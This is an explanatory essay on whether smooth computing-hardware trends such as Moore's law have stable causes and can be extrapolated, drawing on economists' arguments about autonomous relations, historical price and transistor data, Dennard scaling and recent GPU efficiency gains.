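# Do smooth trends in computing hardware have stable causes, and can they be extrapolated?

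## What would make a hardware trend more than a pattern in the data?

Computing hardware has improved at a fairly steady percentage rate for more than half a century. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. Processor speed, disk space per dollar and computation per dollar have followed similar trends. Engineers use these trends to plan products, and forecasters extrapolate them much further, even to predict when powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will then improve. How far the trends can safely be extrapolated depends on why they have held so far.

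### Straight lines on a logarithmic plot

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, then stays constant, and its size after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T),

where T is the doubling time. Growth of 40% a year means a doubling time of about two years. After ten years the quantity stands at 29 times its starting value and after twenty at almost 840 times, so on an ordinary graph the early years vanish into the bottom axis. A logarithmic plot gives equal height to equal ratios: the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The format has a cost, though. A forecast that misses by a factor of two lands only a sliver away from the line, which makes the plot forgiving to anyone who extends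 it with a ruler.

Moore's original trend line had five points, the first a single transistor, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) by the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack. The line in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest, a narrower measure than most retellings suggest. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but past some number, too many chips are defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50. Moore expected it to reach roughly 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975, and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years.

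Moore gave physical and engineering reasons for his extrapolation. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch at the tolerances manufacturers already used, and he argued that a flat chip has enough surface to shed its heat. He knew of no physical barrier to raising the share of working chips, and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed." His forecast of continued doubling therefore depended on people doing that work. By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, one doubling short of the target.

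Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in the number of components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32 times. Together these explain a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called device and circuit cleverness, which largely meant removing wasted space between components. He judged that little wasted space remained and that cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the number of components only about every 1.7 years. From these causes, Moore expected the annual doubling to slow to about one every two years by the end of the decade, although the plotted points showed no sign of slowing.

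The episode supports looking at causes, although the memory design that persuaded Moore that the wasted space was nearly gone proved too error-prone, and Intel dropped it. Logic chips such as microprocessors still doubled about every two years afterward, while memory chips, according to IEEE Spectrum, took about 18 months.

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, but people often credit it with gains in clock speed and price-performance, which that number does not guarantee. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. For decades it rose along with the transistor count because smaller transistors were also faster. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) dates the breakdown of the trend in serial processor speed, the speed at which a processor works through one step after another, to 2004, while transistor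 density kept to its trend. Price-performance, the number of computing operations per second per dollar, depends on the transistor count but also on what chips cost to make and how well designers use the transistors. Showing that one of these three measures has grown steadily therefore does not show that the other two have.

### A car on a flat road

The slowdown that Moore foresaw came from a driver, a cause that would change the trend if the cause itself changed. Research effort, investment and the shrinking of transistors are all possible drivers. A surface regularity, by contrast, is a stable pattern in outcomes that may not survive a change in its causes. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "surface regularity" for trends in computing, but economists had worked out the idea long before.

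The economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the classic illustration in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Suppose someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each throttle position. The resulting relation may be accurate enough to drive the car at any chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. It lacks what Haavelmo called autonomy. A relation has more autonomy if it would survive a wider range of changes elsewhere in the system. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy with respect to the car, because they describe how some parts behave whatever happens to the rest.

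Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy from the length of its record. Autonomy depends on which changes the relation would survive, including changes that haven't happened, whereas a record covers only those that have. For example, fifty years of perfect throttle data from a flat road would not show a driver how the car responds to the throttle on hills.

Haavelmo also explained why we can't tell from the data that a relation might break. A factor has potential influence if altering it would alter the outcome. It has what he called factual influence only if it varied in the observations. The slope of the road has a large potential influence on speed, but it had no factual influence in these tests because it didn't vary. Anyone fitting a formula to the records would leave slope out and lose no accuracy. Haavelmo thought that economists constantly discarded factors that could have explained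 a later break, because the observed relations looked simpler than theory had led them to expect.

### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

A famous break of this kind concerned inflation and unemployment. A. W. H. Phillips studied the United Kingdom from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages rose quickly when unemployment was low and slowly when it was high. The relation looked reliable because the curve he fitted to the years up to 1913 also lay close to the observations for 1948 to 1957 (Humphrey 1986).

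American data for the 1960s showed a similar curve with price inflation in place of wages, and many economists began to treat it as a set of options governments could choose from. According to Kevin Hoover's account for Econlib, an online economics library, the curve implied that a government could cut unemployment from 6% to 5% by accepting a little over half a percentage point of extra inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that workers care about what their wages will buy, so higher inflation can draw more people into work only while it takes them by surprise. Events in the 1970s supported their objection. Average inflation rose from about 2.5% to about 7%, and unemployment rose from about 4% to above 6%, although the curve implied that it should fall.

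In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned the lesson into a general argument, now known as the Lucas critique: a statistical relation can shift when the behaviour or policy behind it changes. A stripped-down version of a model that Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used shows how this works. Let

output above its normal level = c × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where c is a fixed number. Suppose inflation has hovered around 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. In a year when it reaches 3%, output rises above normal by c; in a year when it drops to 1%, output falls below normal by c. A statistician who plots the two sees a reliable trade-off and has no reason to include expectations, since they never moved. Now let the government choose 7% inflation for good. Once people expect 7%, the bracket is zero and the gain in output is gone. The number c never changed. What the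 statistician took for a law was the formula with one term standing still.

Lucas also argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence about what would follow from a change of policy, a point that bears on every successful trend line. He accepted that the economic models of his day forecast well a few quarters ahead. But forecasters had achieved this partly by re-adjusting their equations whenever recent errors piled up on one side, which works for the next quarter but doesn't show what would happen under a different regime.

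Lucas's critique applies only partly to hardware. He was writing about people who revise their decisions when they see the rules change. Chip companies have expectations too, and their research budgets respond to them, but much of what could disturb a hardware trend, such as a physical limit, doesn't depend on expectations. Haavelmo's more general point covers those cases better. Neither argument proves that a given trend will break, or in which direction. Even the Phillips curve became useful again once economists added the missing driver, expected inflation. Hoover writes that the revised curve became part of almost every forecasting model that governments and businesses use.

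### Two worlds with the same curve

The same steady trend in chip density could have very different explanations. It could be a law that holds regardless of human action, in which case density would double on schedule whatever companies spent. It could have identifiable causes that will last, such as a steady supply of engineers working on a problem that gets no harder. Or it could depend on conditions that are themselves changing, such as research budgets that have to keep growing, in which case the trend would slow when the budgets stopped growing.

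Mack argues that "nothing about Moore's Law was inevitable" and credits hard work, ingenuity and market incentives. This is an interpretation of history rather than a measurement, but it is hard to see how chips could keep improving if nobody worked on them. Mack also calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, which companies strove to keep up with for fear of falling behind their competitors. This suggests a weaker and more plausible form of the indifferent law, in which companies always put in whatever effort is needed to stay on schedule, and the trend holds for as long as they can afford it.

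A simplified example shows how little the curve can settle by itself. Suppose that

annual growth in performance = research effort × research productivity,

where research productivity is the rate of improvement obtained per unit of research effort. Many models of long-run economic growth have this form, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, point out. In world A, effort and productivity both stay constant and performance grows 40% a year. In world B, productivity falls 7% a year, and effort grows just fast enough to make up for it, which takes a little over 7% (7.5%, to be exact). Performance in world B also grows 40% a year. The two curves coincide at every point, and no statistical method applied to performance alone can separate them.

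If research effort then stays constant in both worlds, performance in world A keeps growing 40% a year. In world B, research productivity keeps falling 7% a year, so after ten years it is 0.93^10, or 48%, of its starting level. Growth there has slowed to 48% of 40%, about 19% a year, and the doubling time has lengthened from two years to nearly four. Over the decade, performance rises 29-fold in world A and about 11-fold in world B.

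An increase in effort also has different effects in the two worlds. If effort doubles once and stays at the new level, growth jumps to 80% a year in both. It stays there in World A, but in World B falling productivity brings it back to 40% in under ten years.

Effort never varied in World A, so the record cannot show whether effort matters. A law unaffected by human action would have produced the same data. The slope of Haavelmo's road poses the same problem. To tell the possibilities apart, one has to look beyond the curve and count the researchers. The 7% in the example is close to the yearly fall in research productivity for chips that Bloom and colleagues report in a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020).

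Someone who has only the curve can still make a respectable forecast by taking the outside view, which means forecasting from the measured trend or the record of similar cases without modelling the details. The inside view starts from a model of how the particular case works, and psychologists have found good reasons to be wary of it. In the experiments that Yudkowsky describes, people predicting when they would finish their Christmas shopping were far too optimistic, and the more detail they pictured, the worse they did. Asking when they had finished the year before gave a more realistic answer. Yudkowsky accepts this result but expects the outside view to work less well when a new case differs from the old cases more than they differed from one another.

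In the example, the outside view gives a forecast of 40% in both worlds, which is right as long as effort in world B keeps growing and too high once it stops. A forecaster using the inside view can anticipate the slowdown if they have measured effort properly and have the right formula. With the wrong formula, they predict the end of a trend that will continue for decades. Which mistake is more likely depends on whether the drivers are about to change.

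An AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, would change the conditions that produced past hardware trends. Human engineers did nearly all the work behind those trends, but forecasts of how fast a takeoff would go often extend them into a period when AI does the engineering. The number of engineers and the speed at which they work could then change far more than they did in the past, and extrapolating the trends cannot show how much difference that would make.

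## How smooth have the hardware curves been?

Real hardware has never improved as regularly as hardware did in Worlds A and B, where growth was perfectly steady. The price of computing has fallen more than three times as fast in some decades as in others, and people have used the name "Moore's law" for several measures that grew at different rates. The famous charts also look straight partly because of which machines their makers chose to plot. The improvement was real and enormous, but extrapolating from it requires the much stronger claim that it was steady.

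### Twelve months, eighteen months or two years

The most widely quoted version of Moore's law has a doubling time of 18 months, which matches neither Moore's original figure nor his 1975 revision. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi compared the versions with the data and quoted Moore's protest: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

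Accounts differ on where the 18 months came from. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, traces it to DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Each new generation of DRAM chips typically held four times as much as the last and arrived three years later, which amounts to doubling every 18 months. As Moore remembered it, a colleague at Intel had combined the two-year doubling of components with rising clock speeds to get a figure for processor performance. Tuomi doubts this because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly, an objection that doesn't apply to Flamm's account.

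By the 1990s writers were applying the 18-month figure to transistor counts, processor power and the price of computing, often without noticing that these were different quantities. Tuomi mentions a *Physics Today* article with a caption that described a fourfold increase every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months, although the data shown doubled about every 26 months.

Moore had also changed what he measured. His 1965 line tracked the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips available, and by 1979 he called the curve a limit. Most of the Intel chips in his 1979 chart fell below it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Meanwhile, Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, had reprinted the 1975 chart in *Science* with a caption that no longer restricted it to complex circuits. Readers could easily mistake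 the line through the most complex chips for a description of chips in general.

Tuomi also found a weak point in Moore's 1975 breakdown of the causes of growth. Moore assumed a chip with about 64,000 components, but the newest chip in his chart had about 32,000. Using the lower number would reduce the factor left over for "cleverness" from 100 to 50.

### What Intel's processors show

The simplest test of Moore's law compares Intel's first microprocessor, which had about 2,250 transistors in 1971, with the Pentium 4, which had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months, as in the popular version of the law, would have given nearly 1.5 billion, which is too high by a factor of 35. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, which is too high by about a quarter. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* puts the growth over these 29 years at 34% a year, continuously compounded.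 This is equivalent to about 40% from one year to the next and implies a doubling time of two years.

However, the choice of end date makes the two-year version look more accurate than it was. It predicted 18 million transistors for 1997, but the Pentium II had 7.5 million. Tuomi plotted all of Intel's processors up to the late 1990s and found that growth had slowed. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade and about every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared. Across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families, doubling took about 54 months.

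Then the number shot up again, mainly because Intel moved cache memory, a small and very fast store, from separate chips onto the processor. In 1998 it released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory. Memory cells pack more tightly than the circuits that do the calculating, so the return to the trend line partly reflects a change in what a "processor" contained.

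Processor speed was no more regular. Tuomi measured it in instructions per second and found that Intel's processors became about ten times faster in their first decade, doubling every three years or slightly longer. After the 80286 appeared in 1982, speeds stopped rising for about three and a half years. Clock speeds roughly quadrupled in the first decade of the personal computer and began to climb much faster around 1994.

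Tuomi concludes that Moore's law "never was valid". This goes too far for the two-year version, which was off by a quarter after the number of transistors had grown almost 19,000-fold. The 54-month figure also needs care, because Intel often sold several versions of one design over several years, all with the same number of transistors, and plotting every version makes the trend flatter than plotting only the most advanced chips. His evidence does rule out the 18-month version for processors and shows that the doublings came at irregular intervals, but Moore's 1975 forecast is still a good estimate of the average interval.

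### From clerks to microprocessors

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), compares chips with older machines by measuring both against a person with pencil and paper. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

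That would be a fall of about 19% a year if spread evenly over the whole period, but almost all of it came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times faster than manual calculation. A statistical test found that the trend most likely changed in 1944, but could not clearly distinguish that year from nearby years. The table gives Nordhaus's estimates of how fast the price fell in each period. The rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 69.3% means the price halves every year, and the halving times are 0.693 divided by the rate.

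| Period | Fall in the price of computing per year (logarithmic rate) | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| From 1995 | 60.8% | 14 months |

Some of these differences may be noise. The accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, but the changes in 1955, 1965 and 1995 are too small to distinguish from no change. Nordhaus found signs of a slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s but couldn't determine exactly when or why it happened. Even so, prices fell quickly for two decades before Moore wrote his article, when computers ran on vacuum tubes and then on separate transistors, so that decline was not caused by fitting more components onto a chip.

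The weakest data come from before 1945. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 early technologies, and estimates for a single machine could differ by a factor of three. The ranking of machines could also depend on who was using them. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. But errors of this size can't explain the break. A threefold error over the 95 years from 1850 to 1945 changes the annual rate by little more than one percentage point, and the rate after the war was about 45%.

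Comparing machines from adding machines to personal computers also requires different measures for different periods. Nordhaus used addition speed for the early calculators, a formula based on memory and calculation time for the first computers, and suites of test programs for modern ones. Errors could have built up as he joined these measures, so he checked the result by having a modern personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. On arithmetic alone, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the joined index. The two figures are close for a comparison that spans 11 powers of ten.

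### One curve, or two?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reads the same history as a single continuous curve, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2007) summarizes his idea that Moore's law also describes the earlier machines and that the rate of advance has itself been increasing. The investor Steve Jurvetson goes further in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), arguing that the pace of innovation is independent of the economy, since neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term path.

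Nordhaus's break in 1944 is hard to reconcile with Jurvetson's view, which would make the curve look much like a law that holds regardless of human action. The break came in the middle of a world war, and just as engineers were replacing relays with vacuum tubes. The date alone can't show whether the war, the new technology or both were responsible, but it gives little support to the idea that no particular event caused the break.

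A third reading came from Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who assembled long records of information technology in 2006. Their six measures covered the storage, transmission and processing of information, each with and without its cost. They treated all six as approximately exponential, with a constant rate of progress throughout. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, then tested that assumption on nearly the same data, using a formula that allows growth to speed up or slow down:

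y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

Here y is performance at time t, α and β set its starting level and pace, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × |λ| years each year. With λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time that starts at three years gets about 25 days shorter each year and reaches zero after 43 years, when the formula gives infinite performance. No machine can deliver that, so a trend of this form has to break down before then.

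Nagy and colleagues found a statistically significant negative λ in all six series, so they could reject a constant rate of growth over the whole record. Their estimates of when the formula would reach infinity were far too uncertain to be useful.

They also tried a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at whatever date best fit the data, much as in Nordhaus's account, and Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. They scored each formula on its fit, with a penalty for each extra adjustable number. The pair of exponentials scored better than the accelerating formula in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than it in four, but the differences were too small to pick a winner. All the curves lie close together over the years with data but diverge widely when extended a few decades into the future.

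A single exponential therefore describes the record from the nineteenth century to the present poorly. It is harder to say whether growth jumped in the 1940s or accelerated gradually, because few good measurements exist from before the 1940s. Nordhaus's later figures count somewhat against gradual acceleration, since progress appears to have slowed from 1945 to 1985 before it sped up. Using a pair of exponentials has a weakness too, because, as Nagy and colleagues point out, anyone who allows for one change of trend has no good reason to rule out another.

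None of this shows that growth was uneven within a shorter period. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, so the slow early decades strongly affect the result. A constant rate might still fit the years from 1970 to 2000 quite well, and most forecasts of computing start from a period of about that length. An average over a long period, however, can hide large changes in the growth rate. Nordhaus (2002) estimated in an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*, that performance per dollar had grown by 30% to 35% a year since 1900. That rate is much too high for the first four decades of the century and too low for most of the rest.

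### How a chart can straighten a curve

Part of the smoothness comes from the logarithmic scale. Nordhaus's chart of computing prices covers 15 powers of ten. Between 1975 and 1985, prices fell by a factor of about 9. At the previous decade's rate, they would have fallen by a factor of 38. Computing in 1985 therefore cost about four times as much as the earlier trend implied, but that gap is only about 4% of the chart's height.

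Plotting only record holders smooths the curve further. A series of records can never go down, and a period without progress leaves only a gap between two dots, which the trend line crosses. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips for 1965 to 1968. According to Tuomi, manufacturers in those years could not make chips as complex as the trend line implied, partly because they couldn't fit enough connecting wires onto a chip's package and partly because they had trouble designing products that would use so many components. Memory chips and pocket calculators let the industry avoid both problems, and new records appeared on the chart again.

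There are still good reasons to use records. When many machines are missing from the data, as in Koh and Magee's collection, it is easier to find the best ones than to survey them all. Records also show what the leading machines of the time could do, though they are less informative about ordinary machines. For example, IEEE Spectrum reported that by 2015 manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, but only a few chips came close to that number.

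The date assigned to a chip can matter just as much. Manufacturers were selling 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but judging by sales volumes, the chips were probably cheapest to produce in 1983. With a doubling time of two years, the trend line rises by a factor of 11 over those seven years. Tuomi notes that most charts of Moore's law come with no explanation of how the chips were dated, so the people who made them could have chosen dates that put the points closer to the line.

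The industry also changed what it measured. Until the early 1990s, it named each generation of technology after the capacity of its memory chips. After that it used the size of transistor features, which mattered more for chips that didn't need as many transistors as possible. Each measure made sense in its time, but if people replace a measure when it stops improving quickly and keep the old name, the trend will seem never to falter.

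Selecting data can create breaks in a curve as well as hide them. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's warning that an analyst can tell almost any story about a curve by choosing the segments. They therefore used a statistical procedure to choose the dates of the breaks, and they declined to interpret those dates as technological revolutions.

Finally, people remember the trends that lasted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* collects some of the broader claims that popular books have based on computing. One book asserts that nearly all of medicine has become information technology and must therefore improve exponentially. Another, *The Second Machine Age*, describes technical progress in general as exponential but makes an exception for batteries because they are chemical devices. Exceptions like this make the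 rule hard to disprove, because any technology that doesn't improve exponentially can be classed as non-digital.

But selecting the best machines can't account for the whole pattern. Selection might make a curve look straighter, though it could hardly produce a trillionfold improvement. MIRI accepts that exponential trends in technology are surprisingly common. Nordhaus and the team of Koh and Magee compiled separate records using different measures, and both found rapid growth lasting for decades.

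### The same computers at different prices

Prices have been much less regular than transistor counts. By Flamm's figures, the quality-adjusted price of DRAM fell about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985 and about 20% a year from 1985 to 1994. It fell only 12% a year between 1991 and 1995, then 64% a year over the next three years. Flamm calculated that the price would have fallen 21% a year if capacity grew fourfold every three years, each component shrank to half its area and a given area of silicon cost the same to process. Prices can depart from such engineering estimates for long periods because they also respond to competition, gluts and surges in demand.

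Economists still don't fully agree on how fast computer prices fell in the past. A $1,000 computer today does far more than a $1,000 computer did five years ago, so economists have to put a value on the improvement. Tuomi compares two studies of personal computers in the late 1990s. One estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell 41% a year, and the other estimated 17%. The gap between the two methods is about as large as the differences between decades that a historian of computing would want to explain.

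The measured rate of improvement also depends on which parts of a computer are counted and which tests are used. Nordhaus estimates that the price of computing power fell 57.5% a year between 1990 and 2002, while two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s found annual falls of 37% to 38%. He attributes much of the gap to the case, ports, disk drives and installed software, which buyers also pay for but which get cheaper more slowly than the processor. For the same 30 machines, sold over 11 months, performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one set of tests and 24% on another.

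Such gaps in growth rates soon make a large difference to price-performance forecasts. A dollar buys over 300 times as much computing after ten years at a logarithmic rate of 57.5% a year, but about 43 times as much at 37.5%.

The cost of a transistor fell more slowly in the decade before 2015 than its long-run average suggests. According to IEEE Spectrum, it fell from $30 in 2015 money to about a billionth of a dollar over 50 years, so it halved every 17 months on average. In the decade before 2015, the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year, but the difficulty of printing such fine features raised the cost of finished silicon per unit area by about 10% a year. These figures imply that a transistor became about 18% cheaper each year, so its cost took more than three and a half years to halve.

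## What changed inside the chips while the curves continued?

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor also made it faster, and a chip packed with smaller transistors ran no hotter than the one before. That ended in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors and computing performance kept rising, but most of the gain came from other changes, such as putting more processors on each chip and doing arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits.

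### Dennard scaling

A transistor on a chip is a switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and the voltage on an electrode above it, the gate, turns the current on or off. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues divided all the dimensions of such a switch, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor k. They also divided the voltages by k and made the impurities that help silicon conduct k times as concentrated. The table shows the other changes, which follow from these three, with k = 1.4 as an example.

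| Quantity | What it depends on | Multiplied by | At k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 1 ÷ (length × width) | k² | 1.96 |
| Current | (width ÷ length) × voltage² ÷ insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | area ÷ insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 1/k² | 0.51 |
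| Power per unit of area | power per transistor × transistors per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation of chip technology shrinks transistor dimensions by a factor k of roughly 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area. Under Dennard scaling, the new transistors are also about 40% faster, and a chip of the same size needs no more power or cooling than the old one. The energy of each switching operation, which is power times delay, falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.7. After five generations, the same energy is enough for about 150 times as many operations.

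The IBM team tested the rule with k = 5 by building transistors of two sizes, one with a channel about five micrometres long and the other about one. After they rescaled the axes by five, the two sets of current-voltage curves nearly coincided. Wires, however, do not get faster as they shrink. A thinner wire's higher resistance cancels the benefit of its lower capacitance, so a signal takes as long to cross the shrunken wire as the original.

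Manufacturers could keep adding transistors after Dennard scaling failed, as long as they stopped running them faster. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* lists processors made with 90-nanometre technology in 2004 and 14-nanometre technology in 2015, by which time Dennard scaling had failed. That is close to a doubling of transistors every two years. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post, argues that the number of transistors could not have kept doubling for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted. This is plausible for the first thirty years but does not fit the later processors.

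### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor never switches off completely. Below a gate voltage called the threshold, a small current still leaks through, and it falls tenfold each time the voltage drops by a further fixed amount. That amount depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. At room temperature, it is at least 60 millivolts in a conventional transistor, and 80 is realistic.

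This kind of leakage was negligible at first because the conventional transistor that Dennard and colleagues started from had a threshold of about 2 volts, or 25 steps of 80 millivolts. Their scaled-down version had a threshold of 0.4 volts, or five steps, and leaked about a hundred-thousandth of the current at threshold. Another generation with k = 1.4 would lower the threshold to 0.29 volts and raise the leakage of each transistor about 27-fold.

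Leakage was therefore like the slope of Haavelmo's road, because nobody could have found it by fitting a line to clock speeds while thresholds were high. Dennard and colleagues did warn of it from the physics, writing in 1974 that the behaviour of a transistor below its threshold "does not scale as desired". They were mainly worried about memory cells, which lose their data when charge leaks away, and they didn't say when the problem would become serious for other chips. They considered dividing the temperature by k as well, which for k = 1.4 would mean cooling a chip from room temperature to about −59°C. But cold silicon conducts more easily, so the current would no longer have followed its scaling rule.

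The problem became serious in the early 2000s, as transistors shrank below 100 nanometres. According to IEEE Spectrum, new materials and manufacturing methods helped, but engineers had to stop making large cuts in voltage so that transistors would switch off properly. Dennard and colleagues had planned on 3 volts for a channel one micrometre long. Their rule would have called for about 0.2 volts at the 65-nanometre gate length in the industry's roadmap for 2001, but processors never ran at a voltage that low. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) describes a test chip from NVIDIA, the AI chip company where Dally is chief scientist. Its transistors are much smaller, but it still needs 0.46 to 1.05 volts, and its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 MHz.

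The effect on heat follows from a standard formula:

power per unit of area ∝ transistors per unit of area × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed.

Under Dennard scaling the four terms change by k², 1/k, 1/k² and k, so their product is 1. If the voltage stays fixed, the product is k², and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. If the clock speed stays fixed too, the product is k, a 40% rise. Over five generations, heat per unit of area would grow 29-fold with rising clock speeds and more than fivefold with fixed ones, not counting the additional heat from leakage.

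### Forecasts of clock speed

Clock speeds had risen from under 1 MHz in early microprocessors to around 3 GHz when heat stopped them. The semiconductor industry expected them to keep rising. Until 2004, the projections in its roadmap, a shared schedule of technical targets, matched the fastest processors in leading supercomputers reasonably well. In the 2006 edition, the industry projected 20 GHz by 2012, with growth of almost 18% a year. Kyu, whose study covers roadmaps up to 2017, still gives typical speeds as "often greater than 3-GHz", so the projection was too high by a factor of about six.

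A forecast based on how chips work can fail as badly as an extrapolated trend if it leaves out a constraint that is about to matter. The industry predicted clock speeds from how fast transistors would switch. Before 2006, for example, it used the time a signal takes to pass through a chain of twelve inverters, the simplest logic circuits. Transistors became about as fast as expected, but a chip full of them could not run at that speed without overheating. In 2007, after processors had levelled off at about 120 watts, the industry added a power limit to its calculation.

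### Substitutes for faster clocks

Designers first used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes this shift as the end of the era of sequential computing. Kyu counts more than 20 cores on some later chips. Higher clock speeds had sped up nearly every program without anyone rewriting it, but the benefit of extra cores depends on how much of a program can run in parallel. If 90% of the work can run in parallel and 10% must run one step after another, 20 cores finish it in 0.1 + 0.9/20 of the original time, which is a speedup of 6.9. No number of cores can make that program more than ten times faster.

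Manufacturers also changed the shape of the transistor. Dennard's transistor was flat, with the gate on top of the channel. In newer designs, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides, or the gate surrounds the channel. Both designs give the gate better control of the channel and reduce leakage. The roadmaps called changes of shape and material "equivalent scaling". Such changes take a long time to develop. Kyu describes a radical redesign of the transistor in memory chips that took 12 years from the first search for a solution to mass production, and barely met the roadmap's schedule.

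Packaging became more important because moving data now takes more energy than calculating with it. In Dally's figures for an older, 45-nanometre process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading a 32-bit number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory nearby, 50 from a memory spread across the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. Mounting stacks of memory beside the processor shortens the distance data travels. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) shows NVIDIA's B200, which has such stacks and joins two dies, or pieces of silicon, each as large as a printing machine can expose at once. NVIDIA sells the pair as a single processor.

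### A thousandfold gain in ten years

NVIDIA makes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel and now run most large AI models. A chart in Dally's 2023 talk shows the speed at which one GPU can run a trained AI model rising from 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion about ten years later. Dally attributes the increase to four factors of 16, 12.5, 2.5 and 2, which multiply to exactly 1,000. In 2024 he extended the chart to the B200, at 20,000 trillion operations per second.

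| Source of the gain | Over ten years | Over twelve years | What repeating it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | Fewer than four bits per number |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | Almost nothing left to save |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 3× | Further shrinking, at rising cost |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 2× | AI models that work with more zeros |
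| Larger total die area | – | 2× | More silicon and more power |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

Shorter numbers save so much work because multiplying two numbers means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. Halving their length cuts the work to about a quarter, so going from 32 bits to 8 reduces it by a factor of 16. This can't go on for long, because NVIDIA went from 32 bits to 4 in twelve years, and only two more halvings remain before one bit. The latest halving also brought only a factor of two by NVIDIA's own count. Dally said in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk (2026) that the easy gains "have been mined", though he saw room for several more doublings and noted that some codes use less than one bit per symbol on average.

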